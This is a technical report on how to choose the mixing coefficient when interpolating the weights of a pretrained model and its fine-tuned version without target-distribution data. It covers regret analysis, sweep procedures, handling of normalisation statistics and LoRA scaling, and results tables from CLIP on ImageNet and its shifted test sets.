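# Choosing the mixing coefficient for weight interpolation without data from the target distribution

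## What is being chosen, and what information is missing

A neural network is a mathematical function whose output depends on a long list of adjustable numbers, called its weights. Training changes the weights a little at a time so that the network makes fewer errors on a set of examples. Developers now commonly train in two rounds. Pretraining uses a very large and mixed collection of data and produces a general model. Fine-tuning continues training from the pretrained weights on a smaller set of examples from one task, such as the product photographs of a single shop. The developer then has two models with the same structure but different weights, and can combine them instead of using either one as it is. Weight interpolation does this by averaging each pair of corresponding weights. The developer must choose the mixing coefficient, α, which is the share of the fine-tuned weights in that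 average.

People average the weights of the original and fine-tuned models because fine-tuning improves performance on some data and often worsens it on other data. A data distribution is the process that determines which inputs appear and how often; in practice, nobody can write it down. In-distribution data come from the same process as the fine-tuning examples, and the fine-tuned model usually does better on them than the original model. Shifted data belong to the same task but come from a different process, which might involve another camera, another country, or drawings instead of photographs. The fine-tuned model often does worse than the original on shifted data.

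Even small distribution shifts can noticeably reduce accuracy. ImageNet is a standard collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated its collection procedure as closely as they could, using images from the same website and period and the same labelling instructions. Across a wide range of models, accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the 10,000 new photographs than on the old ones. Chance could account for about one point of that. Over-tuning to the old test images is an unlikely explanation, because the newest models would then have gained least on the new set, whereas each extra point on the old set came with about 1.1 points on the new one. The remaining explanation was a difference between the two distributions, even though the researchers had tried hard to avoid one.

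### The interpolation formula

Write θ_pre for the pretrained weights and θ_ft for the fine-tuned ones. The interpolated model has the weights

θ(α) = (1 − α)·θ_pre + α·θ_ft, with α between 0 and 1.

If a weight is 0.20 in the pretrained model and 0.60 in the fine-tuned one, α = 0.25 makes it 0.30. The same α applies to every weight, so α = 0 gives the pretrained model and α = 1 gives the fine-tuned one. The result is a single network, no larger or slower than either original. Trying another α requires averaging the weights again and testing the new network, but no training.

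Averaging weights is an old idea in optimisation. In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) used it to keep a fine-tuned model accurate on shifted data. Their method, WiSE-FT (weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning), fine-tunes a pretrained model as usual, then interpolates between the weights from before and after fine-tuning. Their code averages every entry in the saved model file, which for some networks includes running statistics of their internal signals as well as the weights. In one of the object-detection tests in *Losing the name before the box* (2026), those statistics accounted for more of the recovered performance than the weights did.

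Averaging the weights of two networks trained separately from random starting points produces a network that does no better than chance. Averaging a pretrained model with its fine-tuned descendant can work because fine-tuning appears to stay inside one region of low error, so the straight line between the two crosses no barrier of high error. *Losing the name before the box* treats this as established, but Wortsman and colleagues were more cautious and left the exact shape of the error surface open.

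That makes the intermediate values of α usable. The reason one of them can beat both endpoints is clearest when fine-tuning changes only the last, linear layer, because averaging the weights is then exactly the same as averaging the two models' outputs. In that setting, Wortsman and colleagues found that the two models made different mistakes, and that the fine-tuned model was more confident on ImageNet while the pretrained model was more confident on shifted images. When two models disagree, the average of their outputs tends to follow the more confident one, which here tends to be the model better suited to the data. On ImageNet and on all five of the shifted test sets they used, some α outscored both endpoints. If fine-tuning changes every layer, averaging the weights is no longer exactly the same as averaging the outputs. The explanation doesn't give the best value of α in either case.

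Sources also differ on which of the two models the coefficient weights. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) applies the same average to language model checkpoints, but its coefficient, δ, is the share of the pretrained weights, so δ = 0.3 corresponds to α = 0.7. Copying a recommended value other than 0.5 without checking the formula may produce a mixture that favors the wrong model.

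### CLIP, ImageNet and five shifted test sets

Wortsman and colleagues did most of their experiments with CLIP, an image model from OpenAI. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million images paired with text from the internet. In each training step, the model receives N images and their N texts and learns to score the N true pairings above the N² − N false ones. To classify a photograph, one writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a lemon", and picks the class whose caption scores highest. A pretrained model used this way, without fine-tuning, is called a zero-shot model. Zero-shot CLIP matched the original ResNet-50, an image classifier, on ImageNet without using any of the 1.28 million ImageNet training images. CLIP is convenient for studying α because the pretrained end of the line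 is already a working classifier.

Wortsman and colleagues then fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet. For their main model, accuracy on ImageNet rose from 76.6% to 86.2%, while average accuracy on five shifted test sets fell from 73.4% to 68.6%. The five are these:

- ImageNetV2 is the set of 10,000 new photographs that Recht and colleagues gathered by repeating ImageNet's own procedure.
- ImageNet-R holds 30,000 artistic renditions (paintings, embroidery, toys, cartoons) of 200 ImageNet classes, from Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*.
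- ImageNet Sketch consists of 50,000 black-and-white sketches, 50 for each of the 1,000 classes, which Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, found through image searches and cleaned by hand.
- ObjectNet comes from Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, in *ObjectNet*, who had paid workers photograph objects in their own homes with random backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints; of its 313 classes, 113 overlap with ImageNet.
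- ImageNet-A contains 7,500 natural photographs in 200 classes, which Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, kept because ResNet-50 classifiers got them wrong.

The collection mixes very different kinds of shift. ImageNetV2 is barely shifted, two of the sets change the medium, and ObjectNet changes how objects sit in the scene. ImageNet-A consists of images chosen because one older architecture misclassified them, and it is hard to think of a product whose users would send such a selection.

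### The decision, and how to score it

A developer fixes α before release and ships one model, without knowing the target distribution, meaning the data the model will receive in use. Wortsman and colleagues often use "target distribution" for the fine-tuning data instead, which the developer already has. *ZooClaw-FashionSigLIP2* (Xue and Xu, 2026), which used the same formula to build a model for fashion search, also uses the term that way. From here on, this report uses it only for the data the model will receive in use.

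Let A(α) be the accuracy of the interpolated model on the target distribution. The oracle coefficient is the α at which A is highest, and the regret of a chosen value α̂ is the shortfall against it:

regret(α̂) = max A(α) − A(α̂), in percentage points.

Take some invented accuracies, in per cent:

| α | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution validation data | 70 | 78 | 83 | 85 | 84 |
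| Target distribution | 62 | 67 | 68 | 64 | 57 |

The developer has only the first row and picks 0.75. The oracle coefficient is 0.5, so the regret is 68 − 64 = 4 points. Picking 0.25 would have given a regret of 1 point, although 0.25 and 0.75 are equally far from 0.5, so distance from the best coefficient is a poor measure of lost accuracy. Now suppose that users send different inputs, on which the five accuracies are 74, 73, 70, 65 and 58. The oracle coefficient is then 0, and the regret from choosing 0.75 is 9 points, even though the validation row is the same in both cases.

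Regret measures only the choice of α, so a model with zero regret can still be too inaccurate to use. Measured regret is also biased slightly upward, because the oracle coefficient is the one with the highest of several noisy scores, and part of its lead is due to chance. On a test set of a few thousand images, a regret of a few tenths of a point probably means little.

Researchers can compute regret because they have the labels for their test sets, but they may also use those labels to choose α. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, studied methods that aim at good accuracy on unseen distributions. They argued that such a method is incomplete without a rule for setting its hyperparameters, the settings that training does not learn, such as α. They also asked researchers to put a disclaimer on any result for which they used the test distribution to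 choose hyperparameters. Researchers are less strict in practice. Xue and Xu tried ten values of α and kept the one with the best worst-case margin over two rival models on the evaluation benchmarks themselves. They call this standard practice for WiSE-FT and consider the risk of overfitting minimal because α is a single number.

They are probably right about overfitting, since ten candidates leave little room for memorising a benchmark of 2,000 queries. But the benchmarks also supplied labelled samples from every distribution on which results were reported, and a developer has no such samples before release. The "optimal α" in the tables of Wortsman and colleagues is also an oracle coefficient. They recommended 0.5 when no domain knowledge is available and left finding the best value for a given distribution to future work.

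### Degrees of missing information

Even a little labelled target data makes the coefficient easier to choose. *Spherical Interpolation for Backward-Compatible Multimodal Representations* (2026), which moves between two models along an arc instead of a straight line, tests how much is needed. For both pairs of models tested, small random subsets of the target data identified the same high-scoring stretch of the path as the full set, though their scores varied more. A developer who can get even a modest labelled sample should therefore use one. Cases where that isn't possible are harder, and they differ in how much information is missing.

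In the mildest case, the developer has inputs from the target distribution but no labels for them. The developer can then measure the models' behaviour on those inputs, such as their confidence or how often the two endpoints disagree, but not their accuracy. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call training under these conditions domain adaptation, and use domain generalisation only for the case where target inputs are also unavailable.

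A developer without target inputs may still know what kind of shift to expect, for example because the app is for sketches or the service is about to open in France. The developer can then find or collect a proxy shift, a shifted dataset that stands in for the target. Knowing the kind of shift is more useful if different shifts need different remedies, and Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues found evidence that they often do. Training on artificially altered images improved accuracy on ImageNet-R, but it hardly helped when a classifier trained on North American shopfronts was tested on French ones, where error rates roughly doubled whatever the training method. In the worst case, the developer doesn't know the kind of shift either.

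At each of these levels, the choice of α rests on an assumption. Wang and colleagues point out that building a classifier that works on the test distribution is known to be impossible without some restriction on how that distribution relates to the training distribution. In practice, which assumption to make depends on the material available.

Developers nearly always have labeled in-distribution validation data, held back from the fine-tuning set. Choosing the coefficient on these data assumes that training and test examples follow similar distributions, as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note for the general case, and a shift violates that assumption. Developers who have other shifted datasets can choose a coefficient that works well on average across them. This assumes that the target shift comes from the same population of shifts. *Losing the name before the box* tests this idea on six cases,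 choosing the coefficient for each from the other five. The six coefficients lay within 0.02 of one another, which suggests that the choice is stable, but all six cases come from a single study of object detectors.

Even without further data, a developer has both sets of weights and can use them to measure, for instance, how far fine-tuning moved the model. The same study conjectures, but does not test, that this distance governs how accuracy changes along the line between them. Finally, unlabeled inputs from the target distribution arrive once the model is in use. A developer who keeps both sets of weights can wait for these inputs before setting α, but then α is no longer fixed before release.

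## Running a sweep and reading its curves

Most ways of choosing α begin with a sweep, in which the developer evaluates the interpolated model at a grid of α values and plots the scores. A mistake in averaging the weights often produces a plausible curve instead of an error message, so a few checks come first.

### Matching the checkpoints and choosing a grid

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model, stored as a list of named tensors (arrays of numbers). Wortsman and colleagues' published code checks that both checkpoints contain the same names before averaging them. *AlphaWiSE* (Jain, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also requires tensors with the same name to have the same shape and represent the same part of the model.

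The output layer can easily fail this check. CLIP builds its classifier from captions, so the pretrained ImageNet classifier already has the right size. But an object detector pretrained on 80 classes and fine-tuned on 22 has two output layers of different sizes, which can't be averaged. *Losing the name before the box* copies such tensors from the fine-tuned model and mixes the rest. For YOLOX, one of its detectors, it copies 80 tensors and mixes 382. The mixture at α = 0 is then the pretrained body with an output layer trained for the fine-tuned body, not the original pretrained model, and it may score close to zero on the fine-tuning task.

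Running α = 0 and α = 1 through the mixing code catches most of these problems. α = 0 should reproduce the pretrained model, unless the code copied some tensors from the fine-tuned model, and α = 1 should reproduce the fine-tuned model exactly. If the two scores are swapped, the coefficient is weighting the wrong model.

Wortsman and colleagues evaluated 21 values of α, in steps of 0.05, but a coarser grid would have been enough. On their smaller CLIP model, ViT-B/16, steps of 0.1 would have found the best score on ImageNet and on each of the five shifted test sets. A grid of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 would have come within 0.3 points of each of those best scores. Linear interpolation is usually good enough to estimate a score between two grid points. *Teaching Time Without Losing General Retrieval* (2026), which adapts a video-search model, uses linear interpolation in its sweeps and averages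 three training runs at every grid point.

### Mixing the normalisation statistics

Some entries in a checkpoint are not weights, such as the running averages stored by batch normalisation layers. These layers, which many image networks and detectors contain, rescale each internal signal to a standard mean and spread. During training they use the mean and variance of the current batch, and they keep running averages of both for use after training. Fine-tuning on new images changes these averages. The developer can mix them like the weights, leave them at their fine-tuned values, or recompute them for the mixed network.

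Published methods differ in how they handle normalization statistics. *Deep Network Interpolation for Continuous Imagery Effect Transition* (2018), an early use of interpolation to blend image effects, interpolated them along with all the other parameters. *SAM-on-the-Curve* (2026) rejects this as mathematically invalid for a non-linear network. The objection is sound because a signal's mean in the averaged network is generally not the average of its means in the two original networks. *SAM-on-the-Curve* instead recomputes the statistics at every point on the path, using 100 passes over clean training data.

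*REPAIR* (2022) gives the strongest evidence for recomputing. In that paper, averaging two independently trained ResNet-50 classifiers produced a model that scored below 1% on ImageNet, even though their internal units had been matched first. Correcting the statistics, which takes about 5,000 training examples, recovered much of the lost accuracy. But those two networks shared no training history, unlike a pretrained model and its descendant.

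For such a pair, *Losing the name before the box* found that recomputing was the worse choice. Its researchers fine-tuned YOLOX on two small datasets of 22 classes each and measured coverage, the share of objects from other classes around which the detector still draws a reasonably accurate box. Fine-tuning had cost 9.74 points of coverage on one dataset and 17.95 on the other. They then moved a quarter of the way back to the pretrained model (α = 0.75) and compared treatments over five training runs:

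- Mixing only the weights recovered 2.74 points of coverage on one dataset and 6.28 on the other.
- Mixing the statistics as well recovered more. The statistics accounted for about 35% of the total recovery on one dataset and about 55% on the other. Accuracy on the fine-tuning task was also 0.80 to 0.95 points higher than with the weights alone.
- Recomputing the statistics on the 185 fine-tuning images left coverage 2.24 to 3.48 points lower than mixing them. Accuracy on the fine-tuning task was statistically indistinguishable.
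- Replacing the statistics outright with the pretrained ones recovered most of the coverage but cost 14.5 points of accuracy on the fine-tuning task.

The third result matters most for a sweep because a developer who looks only at in-distribution accuracy can't tell mixing from recomputing, although the two differ by several points on other data. The evidence comes from one detector and concerns coverage rather than classification accuracy. Still, mixing everything seems the better default for a pretrained model and its own descendant. Anyone publishing a sweep should state which treatment they used.

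This question does not arise for many models. CLIP's transformer encoders use layer normalisation, which computes its statistics for each input and stores none. Jain and colleagues had one encoder with batch normalisation, and they replaced those layers with a type that also stores no statistics.

### Scaling a LoRA update is the same operation

Developers often fine-tune large models with LoRA (low-rank adaptation). It freezes each pretrained weight matrix W₀, trains two thin matrices B and A, and adds their product to W₀. The fine-tuned matrix is W₀ + sBA, where s is a fixed scale. Putting this into the interpolation formula gives

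(1 − α)·W₀ + α·(W₀ + sBA) = W₀ + α·sBA.

Multiplying the LoRA update by α is therefore exactly the same as averaging two full models, as *Teaching Time Without Losing General Retrieval* notes. That paper also multiplies the change in the output head by α, because fine-tuning altered the head too. *Efficient and Versatile Robust Fine-Tuning of Zero-shot Models* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2024) derives the same identity for a different adapter, a small matrix inserted after a pretrained layer. In both cases, a sweep needs one full model and one small file instead of two full models.

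It is easy to apply the scaling twice. Code that multiplies both B and A by α scales the update by α², so an intended 0.5 becomes 0.25. *PEFT-Arena* (2026) multiplies each factor by √α, which scales the update by α. For adapters that rotate the pretrained weights instead of adding to them, the study scales the rotation, and the resulting path is not the straight line between the two models.

The name alpha can also cause confusion, because LoRA has its own setting called alpha. The scale s is LoRA's alpha divided by the rank, the width of the thin matrices. *Reasoning-Oriented Post-Training and Inference-Time LoRA Rescaling for Audio-Dependent Question Answering* (2026) varies LoRA's alpha after training, which amounts to a sweep. The mixing coefficient is the new value divided by the value used in training, so lowering LoRA's alpha from 32 to 16 gives a mixing coefficient of 0.5, not 16.

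### Looking for a collapse in the middle of the path

Once the scores are in, the first thing to look for is a stretch where the mixture is much worse than it should be. The usual measure is the loss barrier, which *BUMP* (2026) defines as the highest loss on the path minus the average loss of the two endpoints. That definition assumes endpoints of about equal quality, and a pretrained model and its descendant are rarely equal on any dataset. Wortsman and colleagues compare the mixture with a straight line between the two accuracies instead:

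(1 − α)·A(0) + α·A(1).

Sending a random share α of the inputs to the fine-tuned model and the rest to the pretrained one gives, on average, an accuracy on the straight line between the two models' accuracies. An interpolated model below this line is therefore worse than choosing between the two models at random. For ViT-B/16 on ImageNet at α = 0.5, the line is at 74.8% and the interpolated model scored 81.7%. Wortsman and colleagues found no α at which the interpolated model fell below the line on ImageNet or any of the five shifted test sets.

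A score can fall steeply without collapsing in this sense. In the detector study, YOLOX scored 80.73 on one fine-tuning task at α = 1, 79.98 at 0.75, 66.61 at 0.5 and 24.18 at 0.25. If the α = 0 end scores about zero because of the copied output layer, the line is at roughly 40 at α = 0.5 and 20 at 0.25, and the mixture scores above it at both. RF-DETR did collapse on the second dataset. It scored 30.08 at α = 0.75, 12.01 at 0.5 and 0.15 at 0.25, where the line would be at about 8.

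In language models, the loss along the path can change smoothly or rise sharply. Wang (2026), in *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, measured loss on English text in steps of 0.1 between base models and their descendants. For four models with ordinary instruction tuning, the loss changed smoothly and by less than 0.1 nats in total. (An increase of one nat divides the probability of the correct next word by about 2.7.) For two models whose developers had continued pretraining on code or mathematics, the loss rose by 6.7 to 7.8 nats, enough to make a model useless. It also rose by 2.7 nats for Llama-3.2-1B, a small instruction-tuned model, so the kind of fine-tuning doesn't by itself determine whether the loss rises. Wang describes interpolating the transformer blocks, the repeated layers in the middle of the network. If the input and output layers stayed at their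 fine-tuned values, part of these rises may come from combining mismatched layers.

Jain and colleagues found a clear ridge in the loss, though their endpoints were two models trained by different methods on the same series of tasks. The loss was 0.69 at the better endpoint and 3.66 halfway between the two. They also used gradient descent to adjust a single coefficient, starting from 0.5. It ended still on the ridge, at a loss of 3.49, while the best point on a plain grid was the better endpoint. A sweep over the whole range takes little compute and protects against that kind of failure.

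If a collapse remains after the developer rechecks the tensor names, the statistics and the output layer, the developer can average the two models' outputs instead of their weights. Wortsman and colleagues found that this also gave a good trade-off, but it takes twice as much computation for every input.

### Where the curves peak

Wortsman and colleagues printed full sweeps for two CLIP models after fine-tuning all layers on ImageNet. These are the accuracies for ViT-B/16, in per cent, at every second value of α:

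| α | ImageNet | Mean of the five shifts | ImageNetV2 | Sketch | ObjectNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.3 | 58.1 | 61.9 | 48.2 | 53.0 | 77.6 | 49.8 |
| 0.1 | 72.9 | 60.8 | 65.7 | 50.8 | 55.7 | 79.4 | 52.5 |
| 0.2 | 76.4 | 62.5 | 68.7 | 52.5 | 57.1 | 80.1 | 54.2 |
| 0.3 | 78.9 | 63.3 | 70.6 | 53.6 | 57.5 | 80.1 | 54.6 |
| 0.4 | 80.5 | 63.5 | 72.1 | 54.1 | 57.7 | 79.6 | 53.8 |
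| 0.5 | 81.7 | 63.0 | 72.8 | 53.9 | 57.3 | 78.7 | 52.2 |
| 0.6 | 82.4 | 61.9 | 72.9 | 53.4 | 56.2 | 77.2 | 50.0 |
| 0.7 | 82.6 | 60.6 | 73.2 | 52.4 | 55.0 | 75.2 | 47.4 |
| 0.8 | 82.5 | 58.9 | 72.8 | 51.0 | 53.5 | 72.7 | 44.6 |
| 0.9 | 82.1 | 56.6 | 72.0 | 48.9 | 51.7 | 69.5 | 40.9 |
| 1 | 81.3 | 53.8 | 70.9 | 46.3 | 49.6 | 65.6 | 36.7 |

ImageNet accuracy peaks at α between 0.65 and 0.75, while mean accuracy across the distribution shifts peaks at α = 0.40. Both peaks are at an α 0.05 lower for the larger model, ViT-L/14, with ImageNet accuracy reaching 87.1% at α between 0.60 and 0.70 and mean accuracy across the shifts reaching 77.4% at α = 0.35. A developer with only ImageNet validation data sees only the ImageNet peak.

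The mean also hides large differences between the shifts. The next table uses the full grid of 21 values for ViT-B/16. Its second column is the fine-tuned model's accuracy minus the pretrained model's.

| Test set | Change from fine-tuning | Best α | Best accuracy | α within 0.5 points of the best | Best α from a parabola |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | +13.0 | 0.65–0.75 | 82.6 | 0.55–0.90 | 0.74 |
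| ImageNetV2 | +9.0 | 0.70 | 73.2 | 0.50–0.80 | 0.68 |
| ImageNet Sketch | −1.9 | 0.40 | 54.1 | 0.30–0.55 | 0.46 |
| ObjectNet | −3.4 | 0.40 | 57.7 | 0.25–0.50 | 0.43 |
| ImageNet-R | −12.0 | 0.20–0.30 | 80.1 | 0.15–0.40 | 0.29 |
| ImageNet-A | −13.1 | 0.25–0.30 | 54.6 | 0.20–0.35 | 0.32 |
| Mean of the five shifts | −4.3 | 0.40 | 63.5 | 0.25–0.50 | 0.42 |

Accuracy on ImageNetV2, a near-copy of ImageNet, is highest when most of the fine-tuning is kept, while accuracy on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A is highest with about a quarter of it. No single α comes within half a point of the best accuracy on all five shifts, because that takes an α of at least 0.50 on ImageNetV2 and at most 0.35 on ImageNet-A.

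The last column comes from a simple model of the curves. Let D be the change from fine-tuning, A(1) − A(0), and let h be the mixture's lead over the straight line at α = 0.5. A parabola through the two endpoints and the midpoint is

A(α) ≈ A(0) + D·α + 4h·α(1 − α),

and its peak is at

α* = 1/2 + D/(8h).

For ImageNet, D is 13.0 and h is 6.9, which puts the peak at 0.74. The lead h is fairly similar across the six test sets, between 6 and 9 points, while D ranges from −13.1 to +13.0. The best α therefore depends mostly on how much fine-tuning helped or hurt accuracy on each test set. If fine-tuning made no difference, the best α would be 0.5. Three measured accuracies are enough to place the peak within about 0.06 here, so the method needs very little computation, but it requires labelled data from the target distribution.

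### What a wrong coefficient costs

Near its top, a smooth curve is almost flat. Expanding the accuracy around the oracle coefficient α* gives

A(α̂) ≈ A(α*) + A′(α*)·(α̂ − α*) + ½A″(α*)·(α̂ − α*)².

The slope A′ is zero at a peak inside the range, so the middle term vanishes and

regret(α̂) ≈ k·(α̂ − α*)², with k = −½A″(α*).

Doubling the error in α multiplies the regret by four. Moving α from 0.40 to 0.50 lowers the mean over the five shifts by 0.5 points, and moving it from 0.40 to 0.60 lowers the mean by 1.6.

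ImageNet-A has the sharpest peak of the six, so it makes a demanding test. Take the peak as 0.275, the middle of its best stretch. Accuracy there is 54.6%, and at α = 0.50 it is 52.2%, a regret of 2.4 points at a distance of 0.225. That fixes k at about 47, and the approximation then predicts the rest:

| α | 0 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured regret, in points | 4.8 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 4.6 | 7.2 | 10.0 | 17.9 |
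| Predicted regret, in points | 3.6 | 0.7 | 2.4 (fitted) | 5.0 | 8.6 | 13.1 | 24.9 |

Up to α = 0.60, about 0.3 from the peak, the predicted drop in accuracy is within half a point of the measured one. It is 1.4 points too high at 0.70, where accuracy is 47.4%, and 7 points too high at the fine-tuned end. The measured curve straightens on that side. Beyond 0.80, each further step of 0.1 lowers accuracy by about 4 points, whereas a parabola would keep getting steeper. On the other side of the peak, at α = 0, the predicted drop is 1.2 points too low. The square law is a good guide to the effect of small errors in α. For large errors, it still correctly predicts a large drop, but the measured curve is needed to find its size.

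This makes the choice of α matter less than the spread of best values suggests. On ImageNet-A, two selection rules that return 0.25 and 0.35 differ by only 0.3 points in accuracy. The same change in α has a larger effect further from the peak, with accuracy falling by 1.1 points between 0.35 and 0.45. The flat top also makes the peak's position hard to measure and not worth measuring precisely. With 7,500 images, sampling error on a single ImageNet-A score is about 0.6 points, more than the difference between α = 0.20 and α = 0.30. Differences between neighbouring values are less noisy, since the mixtures get mostly the same images right, but which value scores highest may still be due to chance.

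The approximation holds only when the peak is inside the range. When the best coefficient is at an endpoint, the slope there is usually not zero, so regret grows in proportion to the error even when the error is small. For example, if the pretrained model is the best choice for some target distribution, mixing in even a small share of the fine-tuned weights can reduce accuracy, and a developer who expects small errors to have almost no effect will underestimate the loss.

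## Using a fixed default

The simplest way to choose α is to use the same value, usually 0.5, for every model, which requires no data and no sweep. This default comes from Wortsman and colleagues, who recommended it for cases where no domain knowledge is available, because it was simple and gave close to the best accuracy in a range of experiments. Later researchers often treat 0.5 as part of the method. For instance, Jain and colleagues compare their own method with a WiSE-FT baseline that mixes the two checkpoints evenly.

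### The regret behind the recommendation

To support the recommendation, Wortsman and colleagues measured regret, which is how far accuracy at a mixing coefficient of 0.5 fell short of the best accuracy on the path. They tested two CLIP models that they had fine-tuned on ImageNet, updating either all layers or only the final linear layer. The table gives the regret in percentage points.

| Test data | ViT-B/16, all layers | ViT-B/16, last layer | ViT-L/14, all layers | ViT-L/14, last layer |
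|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| ImageNet-R | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| ImageNet Sketch | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| ObjectNet | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| ImageNet-A | 2.4 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| Mean of the five shifts | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Combined average | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The regret of 0 to 0.4 points quoted in favour of 0.5 comes from the last row, the combined average. This average gives equal weight to ImageNet accuracy and mean accuracy on the five shifted sets, which favours a middle value of α. For ViT-B/16 with all layers changed, ImageNet accuracy peaks at an α of about 0.7 and the mean of the shifts at 0.4, so the combined average peaks between them, at 0.50 to 0.55. The regret figure therefore applies to a product that receives ImageNet-like photographs half the time and an even mix of the five shifts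 the other half.

The regret is larger for developers whose users all send one kind of image. For the same model, it is 2.4 points on ImageNet-A and 1.4 on ImageNet-R. The five separate regrets average about 1.0 point, twice the 0.5 in the row for the mean of the shifts, because that row compares α = 0.5 with the best single coefficient for all five sets rather than the best coefficient for each.

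These losses are small compared with those from releasing the fine-tuned ViT-B/16 without any mixing, which has a regret of 9.7 points on the mean of the shifts and 17.9 on ImageNet-A. Most of the benefit therefore comes from mixing at all. An even mix also beat the fine-tuned CLIP model on in-distribution data, by 0.6 to 2.8 points on seven datasets, including ImageNet and collections of cars, textures and food. The best α added at most another 0.6 points.

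### Other pretrained models

Wortsman and colleagues repeated the ImageNet experiment with four models other than CLIP. ALIGN, BASIC-M and BASIC-L were, like CLIP, trained on images paired with text, while a ViT-H/14 was trained to classify JFT-300M, a large image dataset with its own 18,000 classes. The next table ranks all six models by how much fine-tuning changed their mean accuracy on the five shifts. The parabola estimate is again 1/2 + D/(8h), where D is the change in the second column.

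| Model | Change from fine-tuning, mean of the shifts | Best α, mean of the shifts | Best α from a parabola | Regret of 0.5, mean of the shifts | Regret of 0.5, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BASIC-L | −7.8 | 0.10–0.20 | 0.20 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | −4.7 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | −4.3 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| BASIC-M | −1.3 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| ALIGN | +0.4 | 0.45–0.55 | 0.51 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
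| ViT-H/14 (JFT) | +4.5 | 0.60–0.70 | 0.62 | 0.4 | 2.5 |

The best α ranges from about 0.15 to 0.65, even though the task and test sets are the same. It is close to 0.5 only where fine-tuning left accuracy under distribution shift roughly unchanged.

BASIC-L is the worst case for the default. At α = 0.5 it averaged 83.4% on the five shifts, compared with 84.1% for the pretrained model, so a developer who cared only about shifted data would have done better to skip fine-tuning than to fine-tune and use the default. On ImageNet-A the regret was 3.3 points, larger than any in the CLIP table.

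For the ViT-H/14, Wortsman and colleagues highlighted α = 0.8 instead of the default 0.5. The two values gave nearly the same accuracy on the distribution shifts (72.0% and 72.1%), but on ImageNet, the fine-tuning task, 0.8 scored 85.2% and 0.5 scored 82.9%.

### Videos, wildlife and satellite images

The same researchers also tested six shifts outside the ImageNet five. Two consist of video frames (YTBB-Robust and ImageNet-Vid-Robust), and two are new collections made to resemble CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images. iWildCam has photographs from automatic wildlife cameras in new places, and FMoW has satellite images from other regions and years. All figures are percentages. The iWildCam figures are macro F1, a score that counts rare and common species equally, and the FMoW figures are accuracy in the region where it is lowest.

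| Shifted test set | Pretrained | Fine-tuned | α = 0.5 | Best α | Regret of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YTBB-Robust | 95.8 | 66.5 | 89.7 | 96.0 | 6.3 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust | 95.9 | 86.5 | 95.5 | 96.5 | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 88.8 | 91.3 | 93.4 | 94.4 | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 92.5 | 95.9 | 97.6 | 98.0 | 0.4 |
| iWildCam | 15.5 | 39.9 | 46.1 | 46.4 | 0.3 |
| FMoW | 23.8 | 46.0 | 49.5 | 49.7 | 0.2 |

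Wortsman and colleagues report that the even mix gained 23.2 points over the fine-tuned model on YTBB-Robust, the largest gain of the six. The even mix also had its largest regret there, scoring 6.1 points below the pretrained model's 95.8%. Comparing the mix only with the fine-tuned model misses this kind of failure. For both video sets, the researchers changed only the last layer, so the numbers may not carry over to full fine-tuning.

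The good results on iWildCam and FMoW are more surprising, because the pretrained model was poor at both tasks. Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, support the iWildCam result. They kept α at 0.5 for CLIP and varied the number of training images from 1,370 to 129,809. Interpolation was the only method they tried that improved robustness at every training set size.

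### Tissue images, where the pretrained model was guessing

Singh and colleagues also tested on Camelyon17, a dataset of small tissue images that the model classifies by whether they contain a tumour. The shifted images come from different hospitals than the training images. The researchers fine-tuned CLIP on the full training set of about 302,000 images and on three subsets of 3,000 to 30,000 images, and tried three values of α. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

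| α | Full set, in-distribution | Full set, shifted | Subsets, in-distribution | Subsets, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.48 | 51.55 | 50.48 | 51.55 |
| 0.5 | 75.68 | 70.60 | 61.33 | 59.98 |
| 1 | 99.47 | 94.27 | 91.18 | 87.71 |

With the full training set, the default loses at least 23.7 points on shifted images. The regret may be higher, since some α between 0.5 and 1 might have beaten both. The even mix also falls below the straight line between the two endpoints, which is at 72.9% at the midpoint on shifted images. For the subsets, the mixture was almost 10 points below the line.

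The likely reason is that the pretrained model had no useful information to add, since 50% accuracy on two classes is no better than chance. On iWildCam, Singh and colleagues measured the pretrained model's accuracy at 9.7% on in-distribution cameras, averaged over species, while guessing among 182 species would give about 0.5%. A poor classifier can still hold useful information, and the even mix seems able to use it.

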